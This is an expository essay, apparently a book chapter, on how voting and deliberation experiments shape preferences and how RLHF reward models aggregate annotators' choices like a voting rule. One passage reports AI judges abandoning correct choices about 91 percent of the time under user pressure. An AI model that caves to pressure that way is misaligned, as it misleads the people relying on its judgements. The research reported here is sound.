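Researchers have long suspected that some voters who enter the polling booth without a preference choose the first name on the list. This is hard to check where officials list candidates alphabetically or put the governing party first, because the first candidate may be popular for other reasons. California allows a fairer test because, since 1975, it has drawn the letters of the alphabet by lottery to set the order of candidates for statewide offices. It then rotates the names by one place from district to district.

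Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study statewide elections from 1978 to 2002. In general elections, ballot order significantly affected only minor-party candidates and candidates for nonpartisan offices. In primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party, being listed first helped all candidates, and it may have changed the winner in about 9 percent of the contests. Voters are evidently more likely to be swayed by position when they can't use party labels to choose between candidates.

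A few such voters can change a result. Suppose that 960 people in a primary have made up their minds and split 490 to 470, while another 40 choose whoever is listed first. If the trailing candidate heads every ballot, she wins by 510 to 490. If each candidate heads half of the ballots, the 40 votes divide equally and the leader wins by 510 to 490. Rotating the names keeps the 40 from overturning the choice of the voters who have preferences, but it doesn't show what the 40 would have wanted if they had known more about the candidates.

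The effect also appears in local elections and in more recent ones. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied more than 29,000 California local elections between 1995 and 2021 in which officials had assigned the order at random, and also report that candidates listed first had an advantage in votes. Because these are real votes, they are better evidence about elections than any survey. However, the ballots are secret, so researchers can't ask the people who chose the first name whether they were indifferent, confused or favourably impressed by it. A lasting change of preference seems unlikely, but vote totals can't rule it out.

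### When one vote hardly matters

A voter who knows which result she wants may still vote expressively, for the satisfaction of showing support, because her vote will almost certainly not decide the result. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this theory in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). Suppose a proposal would tax everyone 10 dollars and give the money to charity. A voter would rather keep her 10 dollars, but voting yes would give her satisfaction that she values at 50 cents. If her vote has a 1 in 10 chance of deciding the result, voting yes costs her a dollar on average, so she votes no. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, voting yes costs her a cent on average, so she votes yes. An electorate of people like her would pass a tax that each of them would reject if the decision were hers alone.

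An expressive vote of this kind is deliberate, and the voter would cast it again if the election were repeated. It accurately reflects her attitude towards the charity but is misleading as a ranking of the two results. Experiments can test the theory's prediction that people will vote for the worthy cause more often when their votes are less likely to affect the result.

In *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (2004), Jean-Robert Tyran held a real vote on taxing all the participants and donating the proceeds, and compared people's votes with the result they expected. People who are sure the proposal will pass or sure it will fail can support it at almost no cost, so they should vote yes more often than people who expect a close result. Tyran found plenty of expressive voting, but it did not follow this pattern. People tended to vote yes when they expected others to do so, as if supporting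 a good cause were more satisfying when others supported it too.

Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni found better support for the theory in 2009. Participants in their experiment chose between an option that was better for themselves and one that seemed morally better, and the researchers varied the chance that a single vote would decide the outcome. The moral option did better as that chance fell. They also pointed out that turnout can strengthen this effect. If voting takes 10 cents' worth of effort and the chance of deciding the outcome is 1 in 1,000, a purely selfish person with 10 dollars at stake will stay at home, but someone who gets 50 cents' worth of satisfaction from voting will still vote. The people who vote in a large election may therefore be more public-spirited than the population as a whole.

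The two experiments can both be right, because they measured different things. Tyran relied on what people expected, and a person's expectations may depend on her own intentions. Someone who plans to vote yes may assume that other decent people will too, which would produce his result even if nobody was influenced by how others would vote. Feddersen and his colleagues set the chance of a decisive vote, so their test of the effect of cost is cleaner, but it is weaker evidence of how people respond to one another in a real campaign. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, reviewed the experiments on the theory and judged the evidence mixed. It is well established that people sometimes vote against their own financial interest, but much less certain that they do so because their votes are unlikely to decide the outcome, since some of them may prefer that the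 charity get the money.

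## Deliberation trials: what changes when citizens discuss before they vote

The experiments on wording, cues and ballots gave people little to think about beyond a phrase, a letter or a place on a list. Defenders of deliberation expect people to give better answers when they have time, balanced information and discussions with people who disagree with them. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, developed the deliberative poll to learn what a whole public would think under those conditions, and organisers have run such polls in many countries since 1994.

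### How a deliberative poll works

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Each step is meant to rule out a different explanation of the result.

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public, so that activists don't fill the room.
2. They survey the sample before sending out any material. Otherwise nobody could tell a new opinion from an old one.
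3. Participants receive a briefing that advisers with opposing views have checked, so that one-sided information doesn't explain the change.
4. The organisers assign people to small groups at random, which mixes their opinions. A moderator stops confident speakers from taking over.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of competing experts. The panel can correct mistakes, and no single expert can steer the room.
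6. Participants answer the original questions again in confidence. The groups don't have to reach a decision, so people have less reason to go along with the majority.
7. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys but takes no part in between. If its opinions move too, the news may be responsible.

People invited at random to deliberate can decline, so those who attend may not be representative of the population. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, describe a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002. The organisers interviewed 1,032 people and paid participants 200 dollars, but only 133 came. About a third of them had been to graduate school, compared with an eighth of adults in the area.

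### Does discussion put preferences on one line?

Majority votes can't cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged on one line so that each person likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. In 1992 the British political theorist David Miller argued that discussion could bring people's preferences closer to this pattern, and John Dryzek and Christian List developed the idea in 2003.

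*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses electricity to explain how discussion might produce what List calls meta-agreement, in which people still disagree about what to build but agree on what the disagreement is about. They first notice that the choice is mainly between low cost and clean air. Then they learn that coal is cheap and dirty, wind is clean and expensive, and gas lies in between. Someone who cares most about the air will now rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about bills will do the reverse.

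Hundreds of people will never fit one line perfectly, so List and his colleagues measure how close they come:

S = m / n

Here n is the number of people, and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line. Suppose twelve residents meet to discuss whether to leave a plot empty, build a small park or build a large one.

| Ranking | Residents before | Residents after |
| --- | --- | --- |
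| Empty plot, small park, large park | 4 | 4 |
| Small park, large park, empty plot | 4 | 4 |
| Large park, empty plot, small park | 4 | 1 |
| Large park, small park, empty plot | 0 | 3 |

With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. Before the meeting, each option is the last choice of four residents, so eight of the twelve rankings fit whichever option goes in the middle, and S is 0.67. The residents' votes also form a cycle in which an empty plot beats a small park, a small park beats a large one, and a large one beats an empty plot, each by 8 to 4.

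At the meeting, three of the four residents who wanted a large park or nothing decide that a small park is better than none. The rankings of eleven of the twelve residents now fit the line from empty plot to large park, so S rises to 0.92. A small park now beats an empty plot by 7 to 5 and a large park by 8 to 4, although each option is still the favourite of four residents.

List and his colleagues calculated S for 13 questions from nine deliberative polls. It rose by 0.10 on average, and by 0.14 on questions that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should meet its demand for electricity. It hardly changed on the three that had received the most attention (Australia's head of state, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport). They had expected this, because people have usually discussed famous issues already. The three famous issues also had only three options each,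 so S could not start far below 0.67 and had less room to rise. The pattern remained after a rough adjustment for this.

Participants' first choices became more alike on only four of the 13 questions. In one of the Texas polls, the most popular option was the first choice of 72 percent of those who named one before the weekend, and of 35 percent afterwards.

It is less clear that discussion protected majority voting from cycles. On all 13 questions, some option already beat or tied with every other before the participants met, so there was no cycle at the top to remove. Discussion did change which option that was in eight cases. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, accepts most of what Dryzek and List claim but thinks it is a weak answer to Riker, because cycles are rare among voters anyway and discussion may not always help. He imagines people who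 all want to end a failed war. One is a pacifist, another wants to start a different war, and a third sides with the enemy. Explaining their reasons may make it harder for them to work together. Mackie values discussion because people owe one another reasons for decisions that bind them all, whether or not discussion narrows their disagreement.

Agreeing on a line also has a drawback. If residents come to see the choice as being about the size of the park, they may stop discussing noise, which is the night worker's concern. Miller suggested that people could vote separately on each aspect of a question, but this works badly when the aspects depend on one another, as when a resident wants a large park only if it closes at dusk.

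### New Haven: separating the discussion from the weekend

Participants' answers could change over a deliberative weekend because of the briefing, talk at home beforehand or the discussion itself. Farrar and her colleagues separated these causes by giving the New Haven participants two subjects, the airport and whether towns should share some of their property-tax revenue. Half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed revenue sharing on Saturday morning and the airport in the afternoon. The other groups did the reverse, and everyone returned to both subjects on Sunday. Participants answered the questions before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

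The table gives average opinions on revenue sharing. A score of 1 means strong support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control, and −1 means the opposite.

| Order of discussion | Before | After the first session | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

Both halves had received the same briefing and had the same chance to talk to their families, but each moved most when it discussed the subject. S followed much the same pattern. During the first session, it rose from 0.47 to 0.78 among those discussing revenue sharing and from 0.56 to 0.63 among the others, who reached 0.84 by the end.

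On airport expansion, by contrast, both halves had become less keen by the end of the first session, and the difference between them was too small to be statistically reliable. The region's largest newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and seven on revenue sharing, so people probably had more settled views about the airport. The change in opinion on the airport seems to have come mostly from reading and conversation before the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that information without organised discussion changes few opinions, but that claim fits the revenue-sharing results better than the airport results.

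The experiment also can't separate the effects of the small groups from those of questioning experts, because each session included both. A participant may have changed her mind because of a neighbour's argument or because of something an official said in reply.

### America in One Room

The best-known recent trial, America in One Room, brought 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. In groups of about 13, they discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaires as the participants.

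The organisers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely partisan. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Republicans and 15 percent of Democrats chose opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 10, and most others who took a position leaned toward their own party's end. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Stanford News (2021) had earlier reported that they moved closer on 22, significantly on 19 of those. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the harshest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed.

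The control group makes it unlikely that the news caused these changes. But other voters might not have reacted the same way, since people willing to spend a long weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusually open to persuasion.

The organisers repeated the policy questions the following July, during a bitter presidential campaign. They averaged each participant's answers on the 26 proposals, with 0 as the most liberal position and 10 as the most conservative.

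| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | July 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five subjects | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

After ten months, about 70 percent of the shift in opinion on immigration had faded, as had nearly all of the shift on the economy. Once Fishkin and his colleagues allowed for changes in the control group, the lasting effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear. But participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote, and later in how they voted. The researchers think the weekend made participants more engaged with politics, which then affected their votes. This is plausible, but harder to establish than the change in answers over the weekend, because nobody assigned engagement at random.

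They also argue that the return to old opinions doesn't matter much if the purpose is to advise a government, because the advice reflects what people thought when the arguments were fresh, and nobody should expect those opinions to survive months of campaigning. This is a fair defence of the poll as a consultation. It is less reassuring for a politician who follows the advice, because most of the voters she will face never went to Dallas, and some of those who did no longer agree with what they recommended.

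### Why some groups move to extremes

Other discussions have driven people further apart. For "What Happened on Deliberation Day?" (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited people in Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and in Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even when they answered privately. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

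Psychologists call this group polarisation and usually give two reasons for it. The first is that people in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. If six neighbours mildly oppose a park, each for a different reason, everyone leaves with five new reasons to oppose it and none to support it. The second is that people want to seem at least as committed as those around them, so each may take a slightly more extreme position after hearing the others' views.

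Both reasons should matter less in a deliberative poll. Random assignment puts supporters and opponents in the same group, and the briefing and the experts supply arguments that a group might not think of. Participants also don't have to agree on anything, whereas the Colorado groups had to seek a common position. Druckman's framing experiments, in which discussion helped most in mixed groups, also support this expectation.

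The Colorado and Dallas trials differed in too many ways, though, for a comparison to show which feature caused the different results. The Finnish political scientists Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä came closer to isolating a cause in an experiment published in 2015. They grouped people with similar views on immigration but gave them information, moderators and rules for fair discussion, and the groups did not move to extremes. Good rules may therefore keep like-minded groups from becoming more extreme, at least on one issue in one country.

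Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, found no strong or regular tendency for deliberative polls to make people's opinions more alike, push groups towards the nearer extreme or let some participants dominate. Fishkin co-authored this study and the others on deliberative polls described here, so tests by other researchers, such as the Finnish one, are especially useful.

### Discussion through an AI mediator

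Deliberation trials are expensive when they require moderators, experts and hotel rooms. In a 2024 *Science* article, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing a cheaper kind of exchange, in which a language model they named the Habermas Machine acted as the mediator. More than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in small groups, considered questions about public policy.

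Each member first wrote an opinion in private. The language model used all the opinions to draft several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the software applied a voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then read the winning statement and criticised it. The system used their criticisms to write new drafts, held another simulated vote and gave the group a revised statement.

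People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Their positions on the questions also moved closer together on average. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

This convergence is harder to interpret than a change in a deliberative poll. The software searched for wording that most members would endorse, whereas moderators in a deliberative poll are trained not to seek agreement. Members can endorse a statement because it offers a real compromise or because it leaves out whatever they were arguing about. "The plot should benefit the whole street" would please the parent and the van owner without settling anything. The high ratings for clarity suggest the statements were better than this. But members never questioned one another directly, and no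 expert was there to correct a mistake they all shared.

Fishkin's group has instead used software to run discussions among more people than human moderators could handle. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, uses an unusually large experiment and a follow-up at the American midterm elections a year later to examine whether people who have been through automated deliberation go on to vote according to the judgements they reached. This is a harder test than a survey at the end of a weekend. Even a clear success would leave open how to involve citizens who do not want to take part, and a democracy that relied on such discussions would still have to count those citizens' votes.

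### What a changed answer shows

A participant who changes her answer may have learned something, given in to the people around her or formed a new preference by thinking the issue through. The evidence is strongest for learning. In New Haven, some participants discussed revenue sharing before they discussed the airport. Their share of correct answers to factual questions about revenue sharing rose from 24 percent before the weekend to 64 percent after the first session. Among those who discussed the airport first, it rose only from 27 to 34 percent. One of the facts was that towns with the most valuable property tend to have the lowest tax rates. A resident who had assumed the opposite might well start to favour revenue sharing without changing her idea of a fair tax.

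Landwehr quotes Viktor Vanberg and James Buchanan's view that a preference usually combines an interest in certain results with a theory about how to produce them. This resident's theory has changed but the interest has not, as with the voter who learned that a tariff was closing factories.

List and his colleagues also found that S rose by about 0.15 among the participants who knew most at the end, and by only 0.05 among the rest. This suggests that people did more than copy a ranking from politicians they trusted. But the knowledgeable half may have been better educated or more interested from the start, and either could explain part of the gap.

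Simple conformity explains the results less well. Randomly mixed groups will usually have the same leading opinion as the whole sample, so people who gave in to their group should have added to that opinion's support. Instead, first choices became more varied in most of the 13 cases.

Friendlier social influence is harder to rule out. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers in Dallas, told Stanford News that participants "began to see one another as human beings" and developed empathy. A Republican who has spent three days with someone a policy would hurt may come to care more about people like her, or he may just feel uncomfortable supporting the policy while they are still in the same hotel. Researchers can't tell which from a confidential questionnaire.

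Farrar and her colleagues also mention a way to test whether discussion makes people better at judging their own interests or more concerned with everyone's. Facts such as people's income should predict their opinions better after the discussion than before if they have come to see their own interests more clearly, and less well if they have turned towards the public interest.

The return to earlier opinions after Dallas is similarly ambiguous. Participants may have forgotten the arguments, or remembered them but found them less convincing at home. Researchers could test this by sending half of the participants the briefing again before the later survey. If those people went back to the answers they gave in Dallas, forgetting would be the more likely explanation, and there would be more reason to treat the opinions from that weekend as preferences.

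## Training AI on human choices: what the learned objective represents

Companies that build chatbots also collect people's choices and combine them into a single ranking. After its first stage of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. To make it useful, developers ask people to compare its answers and train it to give the kind of answer those people choose. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rests on much the same assumptions as the preference model of voting and is open to many of the same objections.

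### From comparisons to a reward model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure.

1. Annotators read a prompt and two answers to it, and pick the answer they think is better.
2. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function r that gives every answer a score.
3. They train the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

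The fit usually relies on a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

chance of choosing a over b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Developers look for the scores that best predict the recorded choices. The reward model can then score answers that no annotator has seen, which make up nearly all possible answers.

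Each claim of the voting model has a counterpart in this procedure.

| Claim about voting | Counterpart in training |
| --- | --- |
| Each voter has a preference before the vote | Each annotator has a view about which answer is better |
| The process leaves the preference unchanged | The instructions and the order of the answers don't affect that view |
| The vote reports the preference | The annotator picks the answer she ranks higher, apart from random slips |
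| A rule turns the reports into the best choice for the group | The fitted scores say which answers the chatbot should give |

The match is imperfect because the Bradley-Terry formula has only one r for all annotators. It treats disagreement between them as random error around a shared scale of quality, so the annotators resemble Condorcet's jurors more than voters with different wants. Some developers seem to want judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper in which the AI company Anthropic hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd" among its annotators. Also in 2022, Google's DeepMind asked annotators whether answers broke rules such as the one against offering financial advice, which an annotator can get wrong whatever she would like the chatbot to do.

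### How much developers still rely on human comparisons

Most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though they disclose little about how they use it. When software can check an answer, as it can with many maths problems and computer programs, developers can instead reward correct answers directly. They can also have an AI system compare answers in place of people, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model judges answers against written principles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the cost of human annotation as a main reason for using AI comparisons.

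*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes pairwise comparisons and rubrics (written marking criteria) as the two dominant kinds of feedback on answers that software can't check. Many developers mix their sources. The training data for *RightDiff* (2026), a reward model, came from a pool of about 109,000 pairs. Professional annotators had compared the answers in some pairs, but others consisted of a working program and a copy with a deliberate bug, and involved nobody's preference.

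Human choices remain important even when machines supply most of the labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), for example, defines an AI judge's bias as any departure from the choices people would make. If those choices don't represent what people want, the labels from an AI judge that is unbiased by this definition won't either.

### Pooling comparisons is a voting rule

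Suppose 51 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 49 percent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others by 51 to 49. But B beats C every time and takes 49 percent of the choices against A, so it averages 1.49 wins per annotator, compared with 1.02 for A and 0.49 for C. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.76 for B, 0.05 for A and −0.76 for C.

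| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first answer | Share predicted from the fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

One score per answer can't reproduce all three results. The best fit instead matches each answer's actual total, so the predictions for A, 0.33 and 0.69, add up to its actual 1.02. An answer's predicted total rises with its score, so the answer that wins most often must have the highest score.

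Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds for any set of answers. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the fitted model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an annotator prefers an answer to each of the others. The Borda count is equivalent to the points system in Arrow's club example. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

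There is a case for B, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 49 percent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromises, which critics say can mean bland answers that nobody minds. Someone who believes in majority rule would choose A instead. Many developers first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, to remove noise. In this example, that apparently technical step would make the chatbot learn to give A rather than B.

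Training can then exaggerate a small difference. In the idealised case, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(s × r), where r is the answer's score and s measures how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often. If s is 5, B's lead of 0.71 makes it about 35 times as common as A, although the annotators were almost evenly divided.

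C affects the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would score higher than B. C might be only a clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below B. Chatbots produce many paraphrases, so this is a practical weakness as well as a theoretical one. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers still have to decide how to measure similarity.

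### The student who needs the grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on its users' feedback, and it learns to mention the grants less.

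Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants and the other 20 each gain 10. Mentioning the grants would raise total utility by 120 units, but it loses 80 percent of the comparisons. This is the intensity problem from the park vote, with the further difficulty that the low-income student can't see that she was outvoted and may never learn what the chatbot left out.

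Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted ranking does match the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every answer. This might hold if annotators merely made similar random mistakes, but it fails for the grants, because opinions about them vary far more than opinions about, say, how to format an essay. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

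*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. The student's case shows why all three matter. Recruiting more low-income students would help, but they would still lose as long as they were a minority and the company recorded only which answer each person preferred.

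### Unanimity, average welfare and honest labels

The Borda result assumes that every answer can have any score, but a real reward model has to calculate scores from an answer's features, which can cause further errors. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that such a model, fitted in the usual way, can rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

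For example, suppose answers differ only in detail and politeness. Sixty percent of annotators like both and score an answer as its detail plus twice its politeness. The other 40 percent dislike detail and score an answer as its politeness minus ten times its detail. All the annotators compare every pair of these four answers.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% |
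| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W | 201 | 500 | 1,201 | −1,510 |
| X | 101 | 500 | 1,101 | −510 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y, but the best-fitting model scores Y higher because it gives a unit of detail about eight times the weight of a unit of politeness. It rewards detail because most annotators choose W over X, which differ only in detail. Y and Z are so similar that misordering them hardly affects how well the model predicts the choices overall.

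Real annotators rarely agree unanimously, and large reward models are more flexible than this one, though Halpern and colleagues cite work that extends the result to richer models. Ge and colleagues also found that the standard fit can differ from the majority's ranking even when the majority's preferences are consistent and some set of weights would reproduce them. They designed a rule that avoids both failures. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that produces fewer violations than the standard fit on both synthetic and real data, but does not resolve how to run it efficiently with many answers.

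In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much average welfare the standard method can lose. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to her own Bradley-Terry formula, with β again measuring how closely choices follow utilities. If β is 5, and a tenth of users would gain a full unit from answer *a* instead of *b* while everyone else would lose 0.044, the choices split almost exactly 50 to 50, just as they would if everyone were indifferent, although *a* is better by 0.06 on average.

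The lower bound on distortion for voting rules, about β/2 when β is large, also applies to every training method if each person makes one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove a higher lower bound of about β for RLHF. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers limit how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour. These are worst cases and may be a poor guide to distortion on a typical prompt.

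One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach the lower limit of β/2. It looks for a way of answering that no other would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than using a single score. If preferences form a cycle, the chatbot varies its answers. In the example with 51 and 49 percent, it would always give A, so the better worst-case guarantee doesn't settle whether A or the compromise B is better. More information might help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population.

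All these results assume honest annotators, but under Borda they can gain by lying, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem would suggest. If the 51 percent pretend to rank C above B, B's average number of wins falls to 0.98 and C's rises to 1.00, so A comes first with 1.02. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the idea of a strategy-proof rule to training and defines a looser standard that allows annotators a small gain from lying.

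A paid annotator who never uses the chatbot has little reason to plan such a lie, and carelessness is probably the more common problem. Ordinary users care more about the result, and a company has less control over them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to judge each user's reliability. This should catch people who click at random, but it might also count against a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style.

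### Do people give the same answer twice?

A chatbot may influence the people who rate it, but their answers can also change without that influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions gave eight facts about each patient, including how many children depended on them and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

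Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated questions changed about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient and less consistent when the facts were more mixed. Their answers look much more stable than those in Converse's panel, but his interviews were two years apart.

Even this much change limits what a reward model can learn. If someone chooses the same patient eight times out of ten, a model that always predicts that choice will be wrong twice. Keswani and colleagues trained separate models on each participant's choices. One common type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for people in whom both stayed steady.

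Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer should probably ignore the later answers in the first case and prefer them in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and doctors with real patients might be more consistent.

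Annotators may not remember their choices well either. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the Swedish experiments on altered answers to chatbot training. Fifty people chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. On 200 occasions, the screen showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to object 91 percent of the time. This suggests many choices were not firmly held, though some people may have noticed and kept quiet. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, and ordinary annotation involves no such trick.

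Wu also tested fifteen AI judges by falsely telling them they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when a user explicitly pressed the judges to abandon a choice, the typical model gave in about 91 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but replacing people with AI judges does not alone make the choices stable.

Converse's worry about people without opinions applies here too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of ratings of chatbot conversations and harmful content. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If these annotators had been answering at random, removing them should have changed a large group's averages less. Their errors may have leaned in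 one direction, or they may have held different views from everyone else, in which case removing them also removes those views.

### Clicks and stated wishes

Social media companies have far more choices to learn from, because every click, reply and pause reveals something about a user. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking posts by predicted engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet.

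Users rated the tweets selected by Twitter's ranking slightly higher overall than tweets from the accounts they followed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The political tweets it selected were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and they left users feeling worse about their opponents. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking. By Samuelson's definition, which infers preferences from choices, this showed that they preferred it.

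The survey answers may be no truer than the clicks. A user may reply to an infuriating tweet because she can't resist, or because she thinks someone ought to answer it. People may also tell researchers that they want calmer politics because it sounds better. Milli and colleagues compared clicks and survey answers on the same tweets, so the difference between them can't come from whom people chose to follow. The difference shows that a company gets a different objective by counting clicks than by asking users.

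Ranking tweets by what users say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets this way, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. This ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a larger pool might include civil tweets from opponents that users would welcome.

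### Noisy answers as a usable signal

Human comparisons are still useful. Where one answer really is better, Condorcet's result applies, and a majority of 101 independent annotators who are each right 60 percent of the time will be right about 98 percent of the time. In Wu's experiments, reward models also tolerated some wrong labels. Depending on the model, between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be reversed at random before the typical gap between the scores of good and bad answers halved.

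Errors concentrated on close decisions did much more damage than random ones, and developers might not notice the damage. When a tenth of the labels were reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but its scores became less informative. When half were reversed, the labels carried no information, and picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. The scores of the chosen answers still rose as the number of answers to choose from increased.

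Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to measure such problems and keep using human feedback. A developer can repeat questions, reword them and change the order of the answers. Someone who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth learning from. If the choice depends on which answer comes first, however, it mainly reflects the order of the answers. A disagreement that persists after these checks is more likely to be real, and averaging it away would be a mistake.

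Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model can detect some disagreement even when the data don't identify its cause. Their model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They trained it on Anthropic data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but they didn't label which criterion each choice reflected. The ranges widened when they combined the two kinds of data. They then scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that one group likes and the other rejects. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the best version scored the harmful answer higher 13 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was only slightly lower, at 66 percent compared with 68.

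Some annotators will disagree even though each passes every test of consistency. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and each may answer the same way every time. To discover this difference, a developer would have to ask them what they meant.

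## When an AI system changes the preferences it is scored on

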